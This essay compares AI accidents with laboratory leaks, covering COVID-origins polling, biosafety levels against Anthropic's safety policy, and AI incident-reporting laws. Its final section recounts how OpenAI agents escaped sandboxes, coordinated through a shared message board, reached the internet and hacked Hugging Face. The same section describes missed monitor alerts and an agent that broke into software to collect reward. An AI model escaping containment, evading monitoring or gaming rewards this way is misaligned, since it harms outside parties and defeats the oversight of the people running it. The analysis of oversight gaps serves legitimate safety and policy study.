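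More records may be released. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported in November that a retired CIA officer disputes the intelligence office's claim that it cannot release more.

### How "lab leak" became a party marker

People in both parties worried about gain-of-function research before the pandemic. The Obama administration paused federal funding for some of it in 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, and the first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017. WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for 'gain-of-function' research* dates the partisan split over this research to the pandemic.

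The split began by early 2020, when some Republican politicians raised a possible leak and several prominent scientists dismissed it. In February a group of scientists published a letter in the medical journal The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, then president of EcoHealth Alliance, had organised the letter without disclosing his ties to the Wuhan institute. In March five scientists wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* recounts both letters and argues that this premature dismissal helped break public trust in science.

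At least some of the second letter's authors were less sure in private. On 17 April 2020, the day Fauci cited their article at the White House, they wrote to each other that they could not completely rule out a leak, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House declares lab leak as 'true origin' of COVID-19*. The messages came out later through a House investigation and gave Republicans reason to complain that scientists had overstated their case, a complaint someone can share while still thinking a natural origin more likely.

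Democrats had their own reasons to be suspicious of the theory. President Trump began promoting it in 2020, when he was also playing down masks and testing and his approval rating was falling sharply, according to Axios' *White House pushes COVID lab leak theory with new website* (2025). He also called the disease the "Chinese virus". People who disliked Trump could see the theory as an ugly attempt to change the subject.

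The lab-leak hypothesis became more respectable in 2021. In May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal Science that a lab accident and a natural origin both "remain viable". The same month, President Biden ordered a 90-day intelligence review, and Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made. In March 2023, both parties backed a bill to declassify intelligence on links between the Wuhan institute and the pandemic. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it 419 to 0, and Biden signed it.

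The hearings that followed were less friendly. A Republican-led House subcommittee spent two years investigating the pandemic. In the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Applauds Trump White House's Transparency on COVID Pandemic* (2025), the chairman said the subcommittee had shown how taxpayers' money reached the Wuhan laboratory "under Dr. Fauci's watch", and in the same sentence criticised social distancing rules. The White House similarly attacks mask mandates and lockdowns on its page. By 2025, accepting the lab-leak theory had become part of a larger case against the people who ran the American response to COVID-19.

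Joe Borelli's Washington Examiner article on AI refers to two events from the summer of 2026, a July order on gain-of-function funding and testimony by Fauci in August. Both have a basis in fact, but the details differ. Trump issued the order earlier, on 5 May 2025, moving to cut off federal money for the research and implying that it might have caused the pandemic, as Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported. On 20 July 2026, the White House science office approved the policy that implements the order, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Trump had given officials 120 days, but they took more than fourteen months.

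The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the policy on 28 July. It bars federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the United States and abroad and restricts funding in countries or institutions with poor safety standards. Its criteria are based on the possible consequences of research instead of a short list of pathogens.

Fauci appeared before a Senate committee the next day, 29 July, but invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and declined to answer dozens of questions, according to AP's *Fauci Refuses to Testify as White House Renews Lab Leak Claims* (2026). Biden had pardoned him in early 2025, but some Republicans had suggested that he could still be charged if he lied at the hearing. His silence is therefore poor evidence about the virus. The release of his pandemic diaries had also revived the argument that summer, Carlson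 reported for NPR in *Animal spillover?* (2026).

The origins dispute bears on whether comparing AI accidents to lab leaks makes people hold anyone responsible. Gabbard's office called the leak unintentional, but Gabbard still spoke of "a path" to prosecuting Fauci, so calling something an accident does not stop people from assigning blame. But much of the blame went to Fauci, an American official whose agency had funded research through an intermediary, and much of it concerned what he said afterwards. The laboratory's staff, who would have had the most direct duty to contain the virus, are seldom the focus of the American argument.

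### What the polls measure

Republicans were more inclined to suspect a laboratory from the start. Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* reports a survey of about 8,900 adults from 10 to 16 March 2020. In that survey, 43% said the virus most likely came about naturally and 29% said it was most likely created in a laboratory. About four in ten conservative Republicans chose the laboratory. The survey ended the day before the Nature Medicine letter appeared, so the letter cannot have started the partisan gap, though it may have widened it.

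Later polls used different questions. In June 2021 Politico and Harvard researchers asked whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory in China or come from an infected animal. In February 2023 The Economist and the polling firm YouGov asked whether the virus originated in a laboratory in China, and counted "definitely" and "probably" together. The question in Rasmussen Reports' *Many Suspect COVID-19 Outbreak Was Not Accidental*, from June 2026, was about a deliberate plot.

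| Poll | What people agreed with | Adults asked | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Harvard, June 2021 | The virus leaked from a laboratory in China | About 1,000 | 59% | 52% | 7 points |
| The Economist and YouGov, February 2023 | A laboratory in China was the virus's origin | About 1,500 | 85% | 53% | 32 points |
| Rasmussen Reports, June 2026 | The pandemic was likely part of a plan by "global elites" to reduce the world's population | 1,259 | 59% | 34% | 25 points |

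A belief can be divisive even when most people in both parties hold it. In 2023, more than half of each party accepted a laboratory origin, but the parties were 32 points apart and nearly half of Democrats did not accept the claim, so a campaigner could not assume that the phrase "lab leak" was safe to use with every audience. Almost as many Democrats had accepted the claim in 2021, when the gap was only seven points. If the two polls are comparable, Republicans changed their minds in those two years and Democrats hardly did.

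Polls on the lab leak may not be very comparable, because wording strongly affects the answers. Morning Consult's *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again* reports that only 44% of adults believed in a leak from a Wuhan laboratory, against 66% in a YouGov poll from the same month. The Energy Department's view became public between the two polls, which could explain some of the difference. YouGov's figure may also be higher because "probably true" is an easy answer to give. Morning Consult found the 44% roughly unchanged since June 2021, and Republicans more than twice as likely as Democrats to hold the belief. The size of the partisan gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same in every poll.

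The Rasmussen poll gives little indication of how many people believe in an accident, because respondents couldn't choose that answer. But it suggests a problem for anyone who uses "lab leak" to mean carelessness without malice. In Pew's 2020 survey, too, most of those who said the virus came from a laboratory thought someone had made it on purpose. Some listeners may therefore take a comparison with COVID-19 as an accusation of plotting, though some people may have agreed with the Rasmussen question simply because they felt distrustful.

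None of these polls measures fear of laboratory accidents in general, which seems to cross party lines more easily. A Democrat can doubt that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory and still fear that the next pandemic will. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios that more laboratories are now doing such research.

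### What reading about a leak does to people

Polls show who believes in a lab leak, but not how the belief affects them. To measure that effect, researchers have to randomly assign people different accounts of the virus's origin and compare their answers. Two experiments did this in the United States in the spring of 2020.

*Narratives and opinion polarization* (Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues, 2024) reports the cleaner test, a survey of Americans in May 2020. One group read two news extracts that blamed the pandemic on error and misconduct in a Chinese laboratory. Another read two about a natural origin, and a control group read nothing. Each pair came from Fox News and CNN, with the outlets' names removed. Participants then gave their opinions on foreign trade, climate protection and scientific progress, and divided 100 points among possible causes of the pandemic.

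The laboratory story raised the probability that people gave to an accident from 21% to 33%, and lowered the probability they gave to a natural origin from 62% to 52%. The natural-origin story raised the probability they gave to a natural origin to 70%. The stories were only a few paragraphs long, and they moved beliefs by around ten points in either direction at a time when many people had not made up their minds.

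The effects on other opinions were smaller. On average, the laboratory story did not change trust in science or views on trade and climate, while the natural story raised trust in science and support for climate protection. But the laboratory story pushed people in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states apart on climate and trade. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a lab-leak story can be polarizing, but it is indirect because Antinyan and colleagues sorted people by their state's politics instead of their own party, and the division appeared on subjects unrelated to laboratories.

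Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020), in *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, studied blame for the pandemic. Between 29 April and 3 May 2020, they recruited 1,071 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them into four nearly equal groups. One group read a short article on a natural origin, one read about a laboratory origin, one read both cases, and one read nothing. The articles changed what people believed about the origin, and those beliefs were associated with support for different responses, such as penalising China or funding more research on animal coronaviruses.

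The laboratory article also made people less likely to see masks, handwashing and distancing as necessary, even when the natural explanation appeared beside it, according to *Conspiracy theories about the origins of COVID-19 outweigh science's influence, researchers say* (2020), a summary from Georgia State University. This is slightly worrying for people who hope that a story about a leak will make an audience more careful. Blaming others for a danger may make people feel less responsible for dealing with it.

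But the article did not represent an ordinary lab-leak claim well. It described both an accidental leak and a possible deliberate one, and said that the laboratory worked on biological weapons, so readers may have reacted to the mention of weapons. It also placed the Wuhan Institute of Virology about 300 yards from the market. The institute is miles away, and the laboratory that close belonged to the city's disease control centre. Bolsen and colleagues also assigned the articles at random but not the beliefs, so the link between believing in a leak and wanting to penalize China may reflect an existing dislike of China.

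Neither experiment measured support for limits on dangerous research, which is the closest counterpart to support for limits on AI companies. Both also predate the hearings, the White House page and the fight over Fauci, so the same texts might now persuade fewer people and divide readers more.

### A phrase that accuses a country

A COVID-19 "lab leak" usually means a leak from a Chinese government institute, so the theory blames China as well as carelessness, and the remedies people propose include sanctions and lawsuits against China. Bolsen and colleagues note that Americans also blamed Chinese people for SARS in 2003, when media coverage portrayed them as unsanitary. SARS had a natural origin, so this sort of blame doesn't depend on a lab leak. It is also embarrassing for the Chinese government that a market sold live wild animals even after the SARS epidemic.

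Chinese officials countered the lab-leak accusation in 2021 by calling for an investigation of Fort Detrick, a US Army research site in Maryland. In April 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have emerged first in the United States. A Chinese reader who sees "lab leak" in a story about AI may therefore think of an American laboratory, or take the phrase as an American insult to China.

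In Europe, the theory is less tied to the American parties. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 the country's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%. *Outsciencing the scientists* surveyed seven European countries and found that at least a third of respondents in each believed in an accidental or deliberate release. A natural origin was the most common answer in every country except Ukraine, where people most often chose a deliberate release.

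The survey also found that people who believed in a deliberate release were less likely to trust scientists, with odds 0.43 times those of people who rejected that belief. This is a correlation, and the distrust could easily have come first. The finding also concerns only deliberate release, so it doesn't show that people who suspect an accident trust scientists less.

An American conservative who believes in a Wuhan leak blames a Chinese state institute and the American officials who funded it. An AI accident might instead involve a private American company such as OpenAI, and the COVID-19 polls don't show whether the same person would be as quick to blame it. A speaker who wants an example of a laboratory accident that doesn't depend on what happened in Wuhan could use the smallpox escape in Birmingham or the foot-and-mouth escape at Pirbright, though fewer people have heard of them.

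## Biosafety levels in AI company policy, and the oversight that was not copied

In September 2023, well before critics compared the AI industry's accidents to lab leaks, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a safety policy built on "AI Safety Levels". These were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Anthropic copied the practice of matching precautions to danger, but it had no equivalent of the federal inspectors who oversee the most dangerous work in biology.

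### The four biosafety levels

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and each adds precautions to the one below. Level 1 is for microbes that seldom make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* (SafetySkills, *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*). Staff need little more than a bench, a sink, a coat and gloves. Level 2 is for microbes that cause disease, such as salmonella. Laboratories at this level restrict access, put up warning signs and handle the microbes in safety cabinets (California State University, San Bernardino, *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*).

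Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious illness when people breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Fans draw air into the laboratory so that it doesn't drift into the rest of the building. Level 4 is for deadly microbes such as Ebola. Workers there typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

A biosafety level describes a set of precautions. The same organism can need different levels depending on what staff do with it, in what volume and at what concentration, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. For example, a laboratory might prepare a patient's sample for a tuberculosis test at level 2 but grow the bacterium at level 3.

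Institutions normally assign biosafety levels to their own laboratories. Michigan Tech's *Biosafety Levels for Management of Biological Organisms* makes the laboratory director "specifically and primarily responsible" for assessing the risk and applying the right level, with help from an institutional committee. The American manual that defines the levels, CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), is advisory, although some laws have made compliance compulsory. Biologists therefore assess much of the risk of their own work, as AI companies do. The main difference is that the most dangerous microbes also fall under separate federal rules.

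### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic at first assigned levels to models. A program that only played chess would have been at level 1, and the chatbots of 2023 were at level 2. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, which made them more like biosafety levels.

A stricter level applies once a model reaches a certain capability. The trigger for the third level, ASL-3, mainly concerns weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now describes it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

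ASL-3 has one standard for deployment and another for security. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic runs automatic filters on users' requests and the model's answers, exempts some trusted users, and pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. The security standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to the weights, to set out fake weights as bait for intruders, and to search its offices for listening devices.

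Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) later described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as one would hope a laboratory would do with an unidentified microbe.

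About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. This may well be right, but a laboratory director can only choose a biosafety level, not change the definition of level 3 a week before adopting it.

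ASL-3 also differs from a biosafety level in purpose, since biosafety precautions keep microbes from getting out, whereas most of ASL-3 keeps people from misusing or stealing the model, which biologists would call biosecurity. Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, the capability most like a virus's. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it had decided that the level of ability it first considered did not require ASL-3. ASL-3 therefore does not mainly guard against a model breaking out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

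### The policy after 2026

Anthropic originally tied the levels to a promise to stop training or deploying models if safeguards were inadequate. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains that this meant pausing if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready.

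In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to carrying out the second list alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

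Anthropic had left levels 4 and above largely undefined, and it has now given up specifying them in advance. It still uses the name ASL-3 for safeguards it already maintains. For more capable models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but it does not prescribe a list of controls. This approach is more flexible, and a list written in 2023 could easily have been wrong. But an outsider can check that air flows into a laboratory much more easily than they can judge the strength of a safety argument.

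Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected some people to be upset about the loss of hard commitments. He pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the promise was weaker than many readers thought.

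One threshold in Anthropic's new policy concerns AI research that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Crossing it brings stricter requirements for outside review but no automatic halt. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Nobody had ordered the pause, and pausing general release doesn't stop a company from using its models internally.

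### Who inspects and who can stop the work

The federal rules for dangerous microbes cover "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, animals or crops. The list includes the pathogens that escaped at Sverdlovsk (anthrax), Birmingham (smallpox), Beijing (SARS) and Pirbright (foot-and-mouth disease). It doesn't include tuberculosis, although laboratories grow it at biosafety level 3. *42 CFR Part 73* has sections on registration, inspections and experiments that need special approval. A laboratory can't legally work with a select agent without registration, which the government can deny, suspend or revoke.

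| | US laboratory with select agents | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level? | The laboratory director, subject to federal rules | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who inspects? | Federal inspectors, who may come unannounced | Outside reviewers whom Anthropic selects |
| Who can stop the work? | The laboratory or the federal government | Anthropic |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee who carries out the policy. This officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of outside reviewers. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

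Outside review has begun, and it is more than a formality. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

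Anthropic could still decide what the public saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. Federal law also keeps much of the information about select-agent laboratories secret, so the public isn't necessarily better informed about them. But the inspectors who see that information work for a government that can close the laboratory, while METR can only publish its opinion.

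The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

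Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. But the developer keeps the full report and sends the state a redacted copy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Anthropic has asked for stronger oversight. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company called in June 2026 for governments to have the authority to block risky models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation on testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic had already started working with such evaluators voluntarily. This arrangement resembles select-agent oversight more closely than anything in Anthropic's original safety levels, but until a law requires it, the company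 can ask the evaluators to leave.

### Reporting a release

A laboratory that releases a select agent must notify the government immediately. *APHIS/CDC Form 3*, from the two agencies that run the Federal Select Agent Program, defines a release as a worker's exposure to the agent or the agent's escape past primary barriers such as a safety cabinet. Laboratories must so report some accidents in which nothing left the building and nobody fell ill. The form has fields for the biosafety level where the incident happened and for its severity, which can be marked "negligible".

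Under Oklahoma State University's *Notification Theft Loss Release or Destruction*, the researcher immediately contacts the university's compliance office. An official there makes sure that the CDC and the local public health agencies know, and the paperwork follows within seven days.

Three American states have written reporting rules for AI.

| Rule | Takes effect | Who must hear | Usual deadline |
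|---|---|---|---|
| Select-agent rules | 2003 | CDC or APHIS | Immediately, with a full form within seven days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the main duties of large developers begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The three laws apply to companies based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, so Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that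 the laws reach practically every major developer in the world.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The equivalent rule in biology would require a lab to report an anthrax leak only after someone had caught anthrax. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a company could dispute that well past the 15-day deadline.

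Illinois's rule may be broader. *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a summary MS Law Group wrote before the governor signed the bill, lists loss of control among reportable events without mentioning injury. But the law otherwise follows California's closely, and a short summary could easily have left out an injury requirement.

Ortega proposes a definition closer to the biological one. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a detailed argument that it does not threaten national security. The reporting duty would apply only after release, and would cover any event that weakened a claim in that argument. If the developer had claimed that a sandbox would contain the model, it would have to report an escape even if nobody was hurt.

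### Danger before release

In a 2025 essay, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compared AI companies to biology laboratories instead of car manufacturers. He argues that testing a model before release can be too late, because a company can use the model internally as soon as training ends, including to work on the code that keeps it inside the company's computers. A model that weakened this code could get out before the release tests were run. Adler therefore wants companies to monitor their models from the first day of internal use.

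The most speculative step is the model using its job to escape, but the argument may not need a scheming model. A reader of the essay considered this step very likely because AI systems asked to improve code already sometimes delete essential parts of it. They could delete a security check in the same way, leaving a gap for a later model to run into.

The same reader thought aircraft testing was a better comparison than a virus laboratory. Besides making his point about an irreparable breach, Adler replied that he had been thinking in terms of lives lost. An internal test flight had not seemed serious enough to him, and a flight with civilian passengers would count as external deployment.

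For most AI accidents so far, the aircraft seems the better comparison. A useful AI agent has to connect to other systems at some point, just as a plane has to leave the ground, whereas a virologist never needs to let the virus out. The virus is the better comparison if a model could copy itself beyond anyone's reach, which is the case Adler had in mind. Under either comparison, companies need to take precautions before release. Even for aircraft, US rules confine test flights to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, because people on the ground haven't agreed to the risk.

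Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, argued for outside oversight in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), a week after OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 breach. She argued that the White House had begun pressing companies to test models before release but was ignoring how they used unreleased models themselves. Biology laboratories, banks and chemical plants all face oversight of what they do on their premises as well as what they sell. Toner also wrote that no existing policy would have required OpenAI to tell the public, or even the government, about the breach. SB 53's definition of an incident supports that claim, since nobody was hurt.

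But she slightly overstated the gap. SB 53 already required large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois adopted a similar duty two weeks before her article appeared, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries give a state some information about internal use, but the company writes them, and they don't replace an inspection.

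Toner first proposes that companies regularly run their pre-release tests, perhaps every quarter, on their best internal models. Regulators would then learn sooner what those models can do. But the July breach happened during such a test, so more frequent testing would create more opportunities for an escape unless containment improved first. Her longer-term ideas address this problem better. They include fixed standards of protection for different degrees of risk, as in biomedical research, and resident examiners like the regulators who work inside large banks. Before a test began, an examiner could ask how well the sandbox was sealed.

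### What the borrowed vocabulary implies about responsibility

As of May 2025, Anthropic had written the ASL-3 standard, decided when to apply it and judged whether it had complied. The virologist Angela Rasmussen criticizes AI companies partly for regulating themselves in this way. Talk of safety levels presents a company as careful, and a reader who knows that biosafety level 3 means sealed rooms and controlled air may assume that ASL-3 has the same sort of authority behind it.

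But the vocabulary also makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance. A company that publishes danger levels has put in writing what it feared and what it thought a careful developer should do, so critics can compare its conduct with its own words. Anthropic made some of these comparisons itself in 2024, when it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, but without a written policy there would have been no commitments to check its conduct against.

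California can fine large developers up to $1 million for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks, which gives companies' promises some legal force. But Anthropic keeps separate documents for complying with such laws, so a regulator wouldn't necessarily be enforcing the policy that uses the biological vocabulary.

The biosafety vocabulary is mostly Anthropic's. OpenAI adopted a broadly similar policy within months of Anthropic's first version, but it classes dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical" and has no numbered safety levels. OpenAI never claimed to meet the standards of a virus laboratory, so critics who want to hold it to those standards have to argue that they apply.

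## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and later breaches

OpenAI has itself published much of the evidence available to critics who want to hold it to the standards of a virus laboratory. On 26 August 2026, five weeks after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it released a technical report on the breach and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give dates for what the models did and, less fully, for what its staff noticed.

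The breach involved two models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out that same month. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI ran them as a very large number of agents, each supposed to work alone in its own sandbox.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble started during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, but the agent kept working at it and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note asking other agents for it in a service that many of the sandboxes shared for installing software. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly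 by using what they had read in the notes.

At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw them using the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

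On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared service. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. This also erased the message board, although the response leaders did not know it existed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

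### The break-in and the admission

About a day after the repair, on 8 July, agents exploited another unknown flaw in the same service and got back onto the internet. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. From 11 to 13 July they used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers, take full control of at least one, and download four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

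Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous AI system. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no safeguards.

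The defenders had to work around safeguards that the attackers didn't have. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of hacking commands (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Fortune). The staff switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run themselves.

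Meanwhile, the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That day an alert about unusual activity finally led OpenAI to stop the tests and investigate. On 20 July it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and on 21 July it admitted this publicly.

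### Who alerted OpenAI

Early accounts conflict on how OpenAI found out. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited two people who said the company realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't reply when Reuters asked what they were. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeated the claim in a way that could suggest the post itself had alerted OpenAI.

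According to OpenAI's August report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, but nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

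So OpenAI discovered the break-in at its own company, but needed Hugging Face's help to discover that the same agents had broken into Hugging Face. The July statement was true of the first discovery but misleading about the second. Reuters seems to have been right in substance. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) had reported the same sequence after an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. Software developer Simon Willison's timeline from the talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), has only one notable difference, which is that it puts the first contact on 16 July instead of 17 July.

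OpenAI was also somewhat lucky. The alert of 19 July concerned the attack on its own network. OpenAI says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might well have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. Keeping quiet would have been a poor option for OpenAI in any case, because Hugging Face already had the name of the server.

By OpenAI's dates, the company called Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days. Either delay is short compared with four weeks for SARS in Beijing or thirteen years for Sverdlovsk, but agents work quickly. The whole intrusion took about a weekend, and Hugging Face's log of it contained more than 17,000 events.

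### What OpenAI chose to do

Some of the risk was inherent in the test. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, so OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its public products.

The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse, because monitoring a model needn't lower its score. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI has improved the monitors with this incident in mind. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

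They had a partial excuse, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Somebody on call could easily have mistaken the agents' movements for a messy attempt at the assigned task. But the alert came a month after another team had seen agents on the internet without permission. Anyone who knew both facts should have been much more worried, and OpenAI apparently had no reliable way to make sure that one person learned both.

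The tests also gave the agents strong reason to keep trying. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board, 93% were among these 198. The agents that did most of the damage were allowed an unusually large amount of reasoning and rarely gave up.

Training probably made this worse. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. That model had also trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. The team that noticed them in May had therefore found a security hole that OpenAI may have been rewarding the model for using.

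OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, with slightly different judgments of the missed warnings. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the shorter account that they "should have". Both sentences mention hindsight, but "should" implies that somebody failed in a duty, which is most of what critics mean by blame.

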